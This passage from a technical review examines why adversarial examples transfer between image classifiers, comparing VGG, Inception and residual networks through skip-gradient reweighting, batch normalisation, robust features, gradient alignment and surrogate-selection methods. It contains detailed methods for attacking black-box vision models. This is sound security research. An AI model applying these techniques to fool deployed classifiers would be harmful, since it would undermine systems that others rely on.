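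A proper test of an architectural explanation would train the same stack of 3×3 convolutions with and without one added component, then compare how well adversarial examples from each version transfer to unrelated target models. Su and colleagues instead compared existing networks that differ in depth, filter size, normalisation and training. They also remark that the most transferable family may vary with the attack, which a fixed property of the architecture cannot explain by itself.

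### Skip connections

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, looked inside residual networks for the part of the gradient that transfers. A residual block with input $z_i$ computes $z_{i+1} = z_i + f_{i+1}(z_i)$, where $f_{i+1}$ is the block's convolutional module. Their Skip Gradient Method (SGM) multiplies the gradient by a factor $\gamma$ each time it passes back through a module, and leaves the part that passes through the skip connection unchanged. For a network with $L$ blocks, the attacker uses

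$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_L} \prod_{i=0}^{L-1}\left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{\partial f_{i+1}}{\partial z_i}\right)\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}$$

in place of the ordinary gradient, which is the case $\gamma = 1$. Multiplying out the product gives one term for each route through the network, and a route through $k$ modules has the weight $\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a route through three modules counts one eighth as much as a route that bypasses them all.

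The reweighting can reverse the direction of an attack. For example, if the modules in three blocks have scalar slopes of 2, −1.5 and 1, the ordinary gradient is 3 × (−0.5) × 2 = −3. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it becomes 2 × 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.75, so a gradient-sign attack would raise the input instead of lowering it.

Wu and colleagues tested SGM with ten steps of PGD and a perturbation budget of 16. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, SGM raised the success rate from 45.0% to 79.9% on a batch-normalised VGG-19, and from 26.6% to 57.2% on Inception-v3. Momentum alone reached 65.4% on VGG-19 and 50.2% on Inception-v3. Wu and colleagues suggest that skip connections carry low-level image information, which is shared more across networks than high-level information is.

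This finding does not easily explain VGG's transfer. If gradients through skip connections transfer better than gradients through convolutional modules, VGG should be a poor surrogate, because all its gradients pass through convolutional layers. That prediction fits the studies in which ResNet-50 beats VGG but conflicts with those in which VGG comes first. Ordinary attacks leave much of a residual network's potential as a surrogate unused, so VGG may have looked better in early studies than it would have beside residual networks attacked with SGM. Wu and colleagues did not test this, because all eight of their surrogates were residual or densely connected networks.

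Skip connections cannot directly explain VGG's lead over Inception-v3 either, since neither network has them. The Inception family allows a rough comparison of surrogates with and without them. In the MI-FGSM tests by Dong and colleagues, Inception-ResNet-v2 transferred slightly better to ResNet-152 than Inception-v4, its counterpart without skip connections. But Inception-v4's lead over Inception-v3, which also lacks them, was more than twice as large, so something else must account for much of the variation within the family.

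### Short and long branches in Inception-v3

Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, a follow-up by an overlapping team, extend SGM to networks without skip connections. They argue that the gradient from shorter routes should dominate the gradient from longer ones. A typical Inception-v3 block has two branches with one convolutional layer each, one branch with two and one with three. Multiplying by $\gamma$ at every convolutional layer changes the gradient at the block's input to

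$$\gamma B_1^\top g_1 + \gamma B_2^\top g_2 + \gamma^2 B_3^\top g_3 + \gamma^3 B_4^\top g_4$$

where $B_k$ and $g_k$ are the branch's derivative matrix and incoming gradient, as before. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the longest branch counts 36% as much as the two shortest.

The table gives success rates in percent for ten steps of PGD with a budget of 16 and $\gamma = 0.6$ for both surrogates. SENet-154 is a deep network that reweights its channels for each image.

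| Surrogate | Gradient | VGG-16 | DenseNet-201 | SENet-154 | Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Ordinary | 29.7 | 14.1 | 11.8 | 29.6 |
| Inception-v3 | SGM | 45.4 | 21.4 | 20.1 | 44.9 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 45.0 | 43.2 | 17.8 | 13.7 |
| ResNet-50 | SGM | 58.7 | 65.0 | 37.9 | 27.0 |

Favouring short branches clearly improves Inception-v3 as a surrogate. Against VGG-16, it makes attacks from Inception-v3 as successful as ordinary attacks from ResNet-50. The gain depends on how the gradient is changed, since a rival method that masks unimportant parameters lowered Inception-v3's attack success rate on VGG-16 to 21.6%.

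Long branches do not explain why Inception-v3 is the weaker surrogate. Using SGM on both surrogates widens ResNet-50's lead over Inception-v3 from 29 to 44 points on DenseNet-201 and from 6 to 18 on SENet-154. Wang, Mo and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for SGM, but their proof covers a small residual model with two inputs, under conditions on its derivatives, and does not deal with branches of different lengths.

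"Skip Connections Matter" did not use VGG as a surrogate, and its formula shows that its method would not change an attack made with VGG. Every route through VGG-16 passes through the same 16 weight layers, so the method multiplies the whole gradient by $\gamma^{16}$. This leaves the sign of every entry unchanged, and therefore the attack too. VGG's transfer cannot depend on favouring short routes, because VGG has none.

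To test whether long branches make adversarial examples from Inception-v3 transfer less well than those from VGG, researchers would need to compare VGG with Inception-v3, both with and without SGM, on the same unrelated targets. If branch length were the main cause, SGM should remove most of the gap.

### Batch normalisation

The original VGG networks do not use batch normalisation, whereas residual networks and every Inception network after GoogLeNet normally do. If batch normalisation makes a network a worse surrogate, VGG would have an advantage unrelated to its plain stack of layers. Researchers can test this directly by adding or removing batch normalisation while keeping the rest of the architecture fixed.

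Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) ran this comparison on ImageNet with VGG-19 and ResNet-50 in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*. Their published averages include each surrogate's own architecture as a target, but the table averages only their results on the three targets outside both families: DenseNet-121, Inception-v3 and the small network MobileNet-v2. The figures are success rates in percent. DI is the random-resizing method, TI is gradient smoothing, and BN is batch normalisation.

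| Attack | VGG-19 with BN | VGG-19 without BN | ResNet-50 with BN | ResNet-50 without BN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 42.8 | 58.5 | 62.6 | 86.9 |
| MI-FGSM | 57.4 | 69.2 | 74.2 | 90.0 |
| DI | 57.4 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 96.1 |
| TI | 53.1 | 63.6 | 66.6 | 89.3 |

VGG-19 transferred better without batch normalisation on every target and with every attack, raising its averages by 8 to 16 points. This helps reconcile studies that disagree about VGG and residual networks. With I-FGSM, a batch-normalised VGG-19 trails the usual ResNet-50 by 20 points, while the original version trails it by only 4.

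The attack also matters. Compared with I-FGSM, random resizing adds 21.5 points to the usual ResNet-50 but only 7.4 to VGG-19 without batch normalisation. Momentum adds about 11 points to each, so of the two, only random resizing clearly favours ResNet-50 here.

However, batch normalisation cannot be the whole explanation. Removing it helps ResNet-50 even more than VGG-19, and ResNet-50 leads by 28 points with I-FGSM when neither network has it. The usual ResNet-50 also never falls behind VGG-19 in these averages, so the experiment does not reproduce Su and colleagues' finding that VGG transfers better than all residual networks.

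The absence of batch normalisation explains even less of VGG's lead over Inception-v3. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues and in *Logit Margin Matters*, the VGG surrogates had batch normalisation and still transferred better than Inception-v3 to the targets they shared. The original GoogLeNet also lacks batch normalisation, yet its 2016 universal pattern transferred less well than VGG-16's. The missing normalisation may still have widened VGG's lead in some studies.

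Benz and colleagues took both versions of VGG from torchvision, so the two may differ in training as well as in batch normalisation. The networks without batch normalisation were also less accurate, by about 2 percentage points for VGG-19 and 5 for ResNet-50. The experiment included no Inception surrogate.

One earlier result seems to contradict theirs. Ravikumar and colleagues found that PGD examples transferred better between batch-normalised copies of VGG-11 than between plain ones when the networks were trained with SGD. But their tests changed the target along with the surrogate, and Benz and colleagues found that VGG and residual networks are harder to fool without batch normalisation. On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 classified 51.3% of images correctly under a PGD attack without batch normalisation and 39.3% with it. A plain surrogate could therefore be better than a batch-normalised one and still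 have a lower success rate, because its plain target is harder to fool.

On CIFAR-10, architecture made almost no difference once Benz and colleagues controlled for normalisation. With batch normalisation, I-FGSM examples from VGG-16 fooled five other networks at an average rate of 72.8%, and those from ResNet-18 at 71.0%. Without it, the averages were 87.0% and 87.6%, but the rates on four of the five targets were at least 98%, which leaves little room for a difference to appear.

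### Robust and non-robust features

Benz and colleagues explain their results with a theory from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. The theory describes a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. For a task with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

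$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \geq \rho > 0$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over images and their labels. A useful feature is robust if it still points to the correct label after the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\right] \geq \gamma > 0$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes and $\gamma$ is a threshold, unrelated to the factor in SGM. Suppose one feature averages 0.8 in the direction of the correct label and an attacker can lower it by at most 0.3. It still averages at least 0.5, so it is robust. If another feature averages 0.4 and the attacker can lower it by 1.0 on every image, its average falls to −0.6. That feature is useful on ordinary images but non-robust, because the attacker can make it point away from the correct label.

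On this theory, adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on similar images learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set to show that such features carry real information. They chose a wrong label for each image by a fixed rule based on the correct one, altered the image slightly so that a ResNet-50 assigned it the wrong label, and used that label for training. Every image looks mislabelled to a person, but a classifier trained on the set recognised 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing would give 10%. The robust features in the new set pointed to the wrong classes, so they could not have produced this accuracy.

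They then trained five architectures, including VGG-16, on the altered images. ResNet-50's adversarial examples more often fooled the architectures that reached higher accuracy on ordinary test images. This supports the idea of shared non-robust features, but the evidence comes from only five architectures and one surrogate. An architecture that resembles ResNet-50 might also be both more accurate and more easily fooled for reasons unrelated to particular features.

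The experiment does not directly show that VGG is a good surrogate, because it used VGG-16 only as a target. The theory also does not easily explain one-sided transfer. If VGG-16 and another network share the same non-robust features, adversarial examples should transfer in both directions, but between VGG-16 and Inception-v2 they transferred well in only one.

Researchers also disagree about the features themselves. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features. These examples did not transfer, and a classifier could not learn from them. This fits the theory's account of transfer but shows that the theory does not cover every adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines whether non-robust features are as useful as natural features, in which case a network should be able to learn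 good general representations from them alone.

Benz and colleagues claim that robust features transfer better than non-robust ones, and that batch normalisation makes a network rely more on the non-robust kind. This could explain one-sided transfer, because a surrogate that relies mostly on robust features would produce adversarial examples that work on many targets but would itself be hard to attack.

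They tested the claim about batch normalisation by training a ResNet-18 on images whose robust features indicated one class and whose non-robust features indicated another. With batch normalisation, the network first relied on the robust features, then switched mostly to the non-robust ones. Its accuracy at predicting the class indicated by the robust features peaked at around 80%. Without batch normalisation, the network relied on the robust features throughout training.

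Another of their tests used VGG-16 itself. They took a photograph and altered an image from a different class until the two produced nearly the same activations in the network's second-to-last layer. They then checked whether versions of VGG-16 with other kinds of normalisation gave the altered image the photograph's label. The other versions did so for 66% to 79% of images when the activations came from a VGG-16 without normalisation, and for 46% to 59% when they came from a batch-normalised VGG-16. The unnormalised network's advantage disappeared when the networks were adversarially trained, which makes them rely mainly on robust features.

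These tests compare VGG-16 only with other versions of itself. The theory can explain VGG's lead over other families only if VGG also relies more on robust features than they do, and the evidence for this is mixed. Su and colleagues measured the smallest changes that fooled each of their 18 networks when the attacker had full access. No network was both more accurate and harder to fool than either VGG network. GoogLeNet was slightly less accurate than VGG and easier to fool, as the theory would require.

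The theory does less well when VGG is compared with residual networks. Benz and colleagues found VGG-16 less robust than ResNet-50, both with and without batch normalisation. When an attacker could change each image by a small Euclidean distance, VGG-16 still classified 15.6% of ImageNet images correctly without batch normalisation and 6.0% with it, compared with 28.0% and 19.5% for ResNet-50. This agrees with ResNet-50's better transfer in their own experiments but does not explain why VGG transferred best in those of Su and colleagues.

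VGG's vulnerability as a target also counts against the theory. A network that relies on robust features should resist transferred attacks, but VGG was easier to fool than the Inception networks in the targeted tests and the 2025 universal comparison. Batch normalisation could explain the result in the targeted tests, where the VGG-16 had it, but Inception-v3 had it too.

### Linear backpropagation

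VGG's gradient also depends on which of its ReLUs are switched on. With weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$ and no pooling, the chain-rule formula for a plain network becomes

$$\nabla_x J = W_1^\top D_1 W_2^\top D_2 \cdots W_{L-1}^\top D_{L-1} W_L^\top (F(x) - e_y)$$

Each $D_l$ is a diagonal mask matrix with a 1 for every active ReLU in layer $l$ and a 0 for every inactive one. Gu and colleagues' survey describes removing the non-linear activation functions as one way to modify a surrogate, and lists a 2020 method by Guo and colleagues among those that alter a surrogate's components. That method, linear backpropagation, runs the image through the network as usual but skips some of the masks when computing the gradient.

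The reasoning behind it is that two networks may have similar weights but different masks, because a small difference in a unit's input can switch its ReLU on or off. Suppose the surrogate's loss for a single input is

$$\max(0,\, x + 1) + \max(0,\, 2.5 - 3x)$$

and the target's loss is the same except that it has 3.5 in place of 2.5. At $x = 1$, the second unit is off in the surrogate and on in the target. The surrogate's ordinary gradient is therefore +1 and the target's is 1 − 3 = −2, so the two point in opposite directions. If the attacker ignores the mask, the surrogate's gradient also becomes −2.

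| Input | Surrogate's loss | Target's loss |
|---|---|---|
| $x = 1$ (original) | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| $x = 1.1$ (ordinary gradient) | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| $x = 0.9$ (mask ignored) | 1.9 | 2.7 |

The ordinary step raises the surrogate's loss and lowers the target's, while ignoring the mask does the reverse. Like random resizing, ignoring the mask makes the attack somewhat less successful on the surrogate but moves it in a direction that the two networks share. This fits the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that transfer comes from the roughly linear behaviour that networks have in common.

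The method has to keep enough masks for the gradient to reflect what the network responds to in a particular image. If it skipped every mask in a plain chain with no pooling, only the last factor of the gradient would still depend on the image.

Unlike SGM, linear backpropagation can change an attack computed on VGG, because removing a mask changes how much each path contributes to the gradient relative to the others. But if this improved transfer from VGG, it would show only that the masks had been limiting that transfer. The masks would explain why attacks transfer better from VGG than from Inception only if they reduced transfer more in Inception networks.

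The number of ReLUs gives little reason to think that ReLU masks explain VGG's lead over GoogLeNet. Every route through VGG-16 passes through 15 ReLUs, 13 after convolutional layers and two after fully connected layers. GoogLeNet has three convolutional layers before its nine blocks, and each branch of a block has one or two more, so its routes pass through between 12 and 21 ReLUs. However, transfer depends on how often the masks of two networks differ, which the count alone does not show. A direct test would apply linear backpropagation to both families and compare them on unrelated targets. If ReLU masks explain VGG's lead, the method should help the Inception surrogates more than the VGG ones.

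## Similarity between surrogate and target

Architecture alone does not explain why attacks transfer better from some networks than from others. Comparing the gradients of the surrogate and the target is more direct, because these gradients determine how much a small perturbation computed on one network raises the loss of the other.

### The effect of a small step

Let $g_s = \nabla_x J_s(x,y)$ be the surrogate's input gradient and $g_t = \nabla_x J_t(x,y)$ the target's. The attacker moves the image a Euclidean distance $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's normalised gradient:

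$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{g_s}{\lVert g_s \rVert_2}$$

If the step is short enough, the target's loss changes almost linearly, and the change is the dot product of the step with the target's gradient:

$$J_t(x+\delta,y) - J_t(x,y) \approx g_t^\top \delta = \epsilon\,\frac{g_t^\top g_s}{\lVert g_s \rVert_2} = \epsilon\,\lVert g_t \rVert_2 \cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients, and its cosine is the gradient alignment. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out. In the earlier example with three inputs, the cosine is 0.76 for target A and −0.22 for target B, where the attack backfired.

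A white-box attacker would step along $g_t$ itself, which has a cosine of 1 and raises the loss by $\epsilon\lVert g_t \rVert_2$. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box increase that a transferred step achieves. Even a small share can matter, because two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0026 in absolute value. A step with a cosine of 0.1 thus has nearly 40 times the typical effect of random noise of the same length.

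The formula holds only if both gradients are taken with respect to the same pixels. For an Inception network that takes inputs from −1 to 1, the gradient with respect to the rescaled input is 127.5 times the length of the gradient with respect to the original pixel values. If the networks take different image sizes, the researcher also has to backpropagate one gradient through the resizing step before comparing the two gradients.

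### Gradient size, alignment and variability

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) bases its account of transfer on this linear approximation. Demontis explains in slides for a conference talk that the size of the target's gradient measures how much a white-box attack raises the target's loss, and that its alignment with the surrogate's gradient measures the ratio of the black-box to the white-box loss increase.

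They add a third quantity, the variability of the surrogate's loss, which is how much the loss at a given input changes when the same kind of surrogate is trained on different data. If variability is high, the attack may climb to a local peak that only this surrogate has. In their illustration, such an adversarial example fails even against the same kind of classifier trained on other data, while one computed on a simpler surrogate works against both simple and complex targets.

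Demontis and colleagues tested the three quantities on handwritten digits, Android malware and photographs of faces. Their models included simpler and more complex versions of logistic regression, support vector machines, random forests and neural networks. Targets with larger input gradients were easier to fool, and adversarial examples transferred better from surrogates whose gradients were more closely aligned with the target's. Examples from simpler surrogates, whose loss varied less, usually transferred better too.

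These experiments did not include ImageNet. It is also unclear whether VGG or Inception counts as simpler, because VGG-16 has nearly six times as many parameters as Inception-v3 but only a third as many layers. The theory makes no prediction about the two families until someone measures the variability of their losses.

### Why the two directions differ

The cosine is the same whichever network serves as the surrogate, so differences between the two directions must come from other terms. One is the length of the target's gradient. Another is the increase in loss that it takes to change the target's label, which is larger when the target starts out confident in the correct answer. If this increase is $m_t$, the shortest step that fools the target is roughly

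$$\epsilon \approx \frac{m_t}{\lVert g_t \rVert_2 \cos\theta}$$

For an attack from VGG to Inception, $m_t$ and $g_t$ belong to Inception, and for the reverse attack they belong to VGG. Suppose the cosine is 0.1, both networks need an increase of 1, and the gradient has length 2 for VGG and 1 for Inception. An attack from VGG to Inception then needs a step of 10, and an attack from Inception to VGG needs a step of 5.

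In *Logit Margin Matters*, Inception-v3 may have fooled VGG-16 more often than the reverse because Inception-v3 was the harder target. Differences between targets do not explain why VGG beats Inception on a shared third target, because the target's gradient length and required increase are then the same for both surrogates. VGG's lead must come from better alignment with that target or from how the surrogates' losses behave beyond the first small step. The same applies to the one-sided transfer between VGG-16 and Inception-v2, where VGG was also the stronger surrogate.

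Most attacks in this field use the sign of the gradient, which adds another source of asymmetry. A step of $\epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_s)$ changes the target's loss by about $\epsilon\, g_t^\top \mathrm{sign}(g_s)$, and the white-box version changes it by $\epsilon \lVert g_t \rVert_1$, where $\lVert g_t \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The share of the white-box increase that transfers is

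$$\frac{g_t^\top \mathrm{sign}(g_s)}{\lVert g_t \rVert_1}$$

This share can change when the networks swap roles. In the three-input example, it is −0.5 for an attack from the surrogate to target B and 0 for an attack from B to the surrogate, although the cosine is −0.22 in both directions.

### Copies and close relatives of Inception-v3

Two copies of the same network trained on the same images should align especially well. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained two copies of Inception-v3 with different initial random weights and the images in a different order. They also trained Inception-v4 and a version of Inception-v3 with exponential linear units (ELUs), which can output small negative values where a ReLU outputs zero.

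They attacked 1,000 random images with a budget of 16, using FGSM and two iterated attacks with 20 steps of one level each. One was ordinary I-FGSM, and the other pushed the image towards the surrogate's least likely label, though any wrong label on the target counted as success. The figures use the narrow count, which covers only images that fooled the surrogate. Each cell gives the percentages for FGSM, I-FGSM and the least-likely-label attack, in that order.

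| Surrogate | Inception-v3, copy A | Inception-v3, copy B | Inception-v3 with ELU | Inception-v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, copy A | – | 56 / 46 / 13 | 58 / 45 / 13 | 47 / 33 / 9 |
| Inception-v3, copy B | 58 / 41 / 15 | – | 59 / 40 / 13 | 51 / 30 / 10 |
| Inception-v3 with ELU | 56 / 44 / 12 | 58 / 44 / 11 | – | 52 / 32 / 9 |
| Inception-v4 | 50 / 35 / 12 | 54 / 39 / 13 | 52 / 37 / 13 | – |

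Even between the two copies, more than 40% of successful FGSM images and more than half of the I-FGSM images failed to transfer. Images made on one copy fooled the version with ELU activations about as often as they fooled the other copy. They fooled Inception-v4 less often, by about 8 percentage points with FGSM and 12 with I-FGSM.

The asymmetry between Inception-v3 and Inception-v4 depended on which copy of Inception-v3 was used. I-FGSM examples made on Inception-v4 fooled copy A only 2 percentage points more often than examples made on copy A fooled Inception-v4, but the gap for copy B was 9 points. Random variation among the 1,000 images could account for some of this difference. Still, a gap of a few points between one VGG network and one Inception network may not be due to their architectures.

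Kurakin and colleagues concluded that one-step attacks transfer best and suggested that iterated attacks overfit the surrogate's parameters. Much of the difference between FGSM and I-FGSM comes from which images they counted. When they counted all images, copy A's FGSM images produced an error rate of 52% on copy B, and its I-FGSM images produced 51%. The least-likely-label attack did transfer poorly, since it produced an error rate of only 32% and Inception-v3 already misclassifies about 22% of ordinary images.

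### Architecture, accuracy and capacity

In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018) compared less closely related networks, namely two residual networks, two densely connected networks and two batch-normalised VGG networks. (This is not the group that wrote *Skip Connections Matter*.) They used 5,000 images that all the networks in the experiment classified correctly. The budget was 15 levels, and I-FGSM took five steps of 5 levels. The table gives success rates in percent for FGSM and I-FGSM, with four of the six networks as surrogates.

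| Surrogate | Attack | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | VGG-13 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | FGSM | 48.5 | – | 38.9 | 33.1 | 33.2 | 28.7 |
| ResNet-101 | I-FGSM | 57.2 | – | 41.6 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 43.2 |
| VGG-13 | FGSM | 35.5 | 14.8 | – | 58.8 | 19.1 | 13.8 |
| VGG-13 | I-FGSM | 26.8 | 10.8 | – | 90.7 | 15.9 | 11.7 |
| VGG-16 | FGSM | 35.2 | 15.6 | 61.9 | – | 21.1 | 15.8 |
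| VGG-16 | I-FGSM | 26.1 | 11.1 | 91.1 | – | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | FGSM | 49.3 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 41.0 | – | 38.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | I-FGSM | 63.8 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 57.8 | – | 73.6 |

Using a surrogate with a similar architecture to the target helped most with I-FGSM. I-FGSM examples made on either VGG network fooled the other on about 91% of images, while examples from the best surrogate outside the VGG family fooled each of them on less than 60%.

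I-FGSM transferred better than FGSM in 22 of the 30 ordered pairs. The other eight were all attacks from VGG to a residual or densely connected network. More steps on VGG therefore greatly improved transfer to other VGG networks but weakened transfer to residual and densely connected ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that the better attack depends on how similar the networks are, but similarity cannot be the whole reason, because iteration also helped attacks from residual and densely connected networks to VGG. The iterated attack may overfit to the VGG family by exploiting details that only VGG networks share.

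The result may also depend on the size and number of steps. In a separate experiment with 100 steps of one level each, VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 on 24.1% of images, compared with 19.1% with FGSM. The two experiments used different random images, so the comparison is only approximate. In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, FGSM also beat I-FGSM for attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, the opposite of the pattern here for residual surrogates.

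The asymmetries were large. With I-FGSM, DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 on 58.7% of images, while VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 on 15.9%. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 19.1%, but its table lists that as the FGSM result.) VGG-13 was not clearly the easier target. ResNet-18 fooled VGG-13 about 9 points more often than it fooled DenseNet-121, but ResNet-101 fooled VGG-13 about 5 points less often than it fooled DenseNet-121. The target's vulnerability therefore doesn't seem enough to explain the 43-point gap. However, residual networks may align better with DenseNet-121, since both have skip connections, and this could hide some of VGG-13's vulnerability.

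To study how a surrogate's accuracy and capacity affect its attacks, Wu and colleagues used many networks from outside the VGG family to attack a batch-normalised VGG-19. The best surrogates combined high accuracy with few parameters. The researchers expected accuracy to help, because accurate networks approximate the same true boundaries between classes and so resemble each other. They could not fully explain why larger networks were worse surrogates.

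Smaller experiments mostly showed the same pattern for depth. On handwritten digits, adversarial examples made with a network with no hidden layers fooled deeper networks 63% to 64% of the time, while examples made with an eight-hidden-layer network fooled the others only 29% to 31% of the time. On CIFAR-10, examples from ResNet-20 fooled a densely connected network 71.6% of the time, compared with 40.3% for examples from ResNet-56. But examples from ResNet-56 fooled ResNet-20 slightly more often than examples from ResNet-44 did.

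Most direct comparisons find VGG-16 a better surrogate than Inception-v3, although it is less accurate and has far more parameters. Accuracy and parameter count therefore predict the wrong order for these two networks, while depth predicts the right one, since VGG-16 has far fewer layers. Depth does not explain why VGG does worse than some residual networks, because ResNet-50 is deeper than VGG-16. The three measures together can explain that result only if accuracy and parameter count outweigh depth.

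### Measuring alignment directly

Wu and colleagues also measured the cosine itself. They suspected that small, irregular changes in a surrogate's gradient hide a direction that other networks share, so they averaged the gradient over $m$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\bar{g}_s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x J_s(x + \xi_i, y)$$

Averaging the surrogate's gradient over noisy copies of an image raised its cosine similarity to the target's ordinary gradient. The noise $\xi_i$ added to each copy had a standard deviation of 15 pixel levels. This result held on 5,000 images for attacks from VGG-13 to VGG-16 and from DenseNet-121 to VGG-13, and adding more copies raised the similarity further.

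Averaging gradients also improved transfer. With 100 gradient computations per image for each method, it raised the success rate from 24.1% to 49.2% for attacks from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121, and from 62.2% to 82.2% in the reverse direction. The researchers changed the direction of the perturbation while keeping both networks fixed, so this result supports the link between alignment and transfer. However, the gap between the two transfer directions narrowed only from 38 to 33 percentage points, so irregular gradients explain at most a small part of the asymmetry.

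### Random starting weights

Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, tested how much the surrogate's random starting weights affect transfer. They trained 102 VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same images and algorithm but different starting weights. Two served as surrogates and the other 100 as targets. For each of 100 images, they computed 100 adversarial examples on each surrogate, paired examples from the two surrogates that had the same attack settings, and checked whether both examples in a pair had the same outcome on each target.

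The outcomes agreed in 80% of cases for untargeted transfer and 82% for targeted transfer, but many pairs agreed only because neither example fooled any target. Excluding these pairs lowered agreement to 27% and 14%. The exclusion could only lower the figures, because it removed only agreeing cases. Even so, the remaining disagreement is large for networks that differ only in their starting weights.

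Katzir and Elovici's attack probably made their results more sensitive to the starting weights. It places adversarial examples very close to the surrogate's decision boundary, where a slight shift in the target's boundary can change the outcome. A stronger attack that uses the whole perturbation budget should depend less on such shifts.

The result is consistent with Ravikumar and colleagues' finding that average transfer rates varied little between copies trained with SGD, because starting weights can change which images transfer without much changing how many do. Starting weights therefore matter more to an attacker who needs one particular image to transfer than to a researcher comparing average rates for VGG and Inception.

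The original image also strongly affected transfer. In an earlier experiment with one VGG-19 surrogate, the share of targets that each example fooled had a standard deviation of 0.45 across all examples, but the standard deviation among examples made from the same image averaged only 0.19. Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker cannot reliably predict whether a single example will transfer, which makes transfer attacks a poor choice when failure would have serious consequences.

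### Choosing a surrogate by measured similarity

An attacker with several networks could try to measure which one most resembles the target. *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?* (Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon, 2023) tests a way to do this with a limited number of queries. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes a measure for organisations that want to test their own networks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) introduces a third measure, based on which pixels each system is sensitive to.

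| Proposal | What it compares | Access to the target | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maho and colleagues | Predicted labels, plus transfer among the attacker's own networks | 200 queries | 48 ImageNet networks, none from VGG or Inception |
| Cox and Bunzel | Internal activations | The target's activations | No experiments of their own |
| *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* | Sensitive pixels and the signs of their gradients | Gradients for classifiers, outputs for image-cleaning defences | ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin classifiers, image-cleaning defences and visual encoders |

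Maho and colleagues measured how far an image has to move along the surrogate's attack direction before the target misclassifies it. They compared this distance with the distances that white-box and query-based attacks on the same target needed:

$$T_{s,t} = \frac{\sum_j \left(d_{s,t}(j) - d_t^{\mathrm{bb}}(j)\right)}{\sum_j \left(d_t^{\mathrm{wb}}(j) - d_t^{\mathrm{bb}}(j)\right)}$$

The sums run over 100 images. The distance $d_{s,t}$ is for the transfer attack, $d_t^{\mathrm{wb}}$ for the white-box attack and $d_t^{\mathrm{bb}}$ for the query-based attack with 2,000 queries. A score of 1 means that the transfer attack was as good as the white-box attack, and 0 means that it was only as good as the query-based attack. If the average distances were 4 for transfer, 1 for white-box and 10 for query-based, the score would be (4 − 10)/(1 − 10) = 0.67.

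FiT, a method for selecting a surrogate, multiplies two numbers. The first is a similarity score, which the attacker gets by sending 200 ordinary images to the target and comparing its labels with the candidate surrogate's. The second rates the adversarial example by how small a change in its direction fools the attacker's other networks, and requires no queries to the target. The attacker computes FiT for each image, so the chosen surrogate can vary from image to image.

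The table gives transfer scores for three attacks when the target's own architecture was not available as a surrogate. TAIG uses gradients averaged between a reference image and the original, and DWP uses versions of the surrogate with some weights removed.

| Choice of surrogate | DI | TAIG | DWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.16 | −0.12 | −0.72 |
| Similarity alone | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.39 |
| Transfer to the attacker's other networks alone | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
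| Both (FiT) | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Best possible | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

A randomly chosen surrogate did worse on average than the query-based attack. Choosing the surrogate by similarity worked better than choosing at random, but testing examples on other networks worked better still and made the similarity score almost redundant. One reason is that the score is symmetric, so it cannot capture one-sided transfer, as Maho and colleagues point out. It also selects the same surrogate for every image.

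The choice of surrogate could matter a great deal for a single image. For a photograph of a tram with DPN-92 as the target, the best surrogate required an average change of 6.94 pixel levels, and the one that FiT chose required 7.50. A random surrogate required 33.3, and the worst required 128.7. These distances assume that the attacker can find the exact point where the target's label changes, which in practice takes a few more queries.

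Cox and Bunzel use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks represent the same images. For each network, the researcher records the activations for every image and builds a matrix of how similar these activations are between each pair of images. With matrices $K$ and $L$ for the two networks, the score is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

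The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how strongly the patterns in the two matrices depend on each other. CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and is symmetric.

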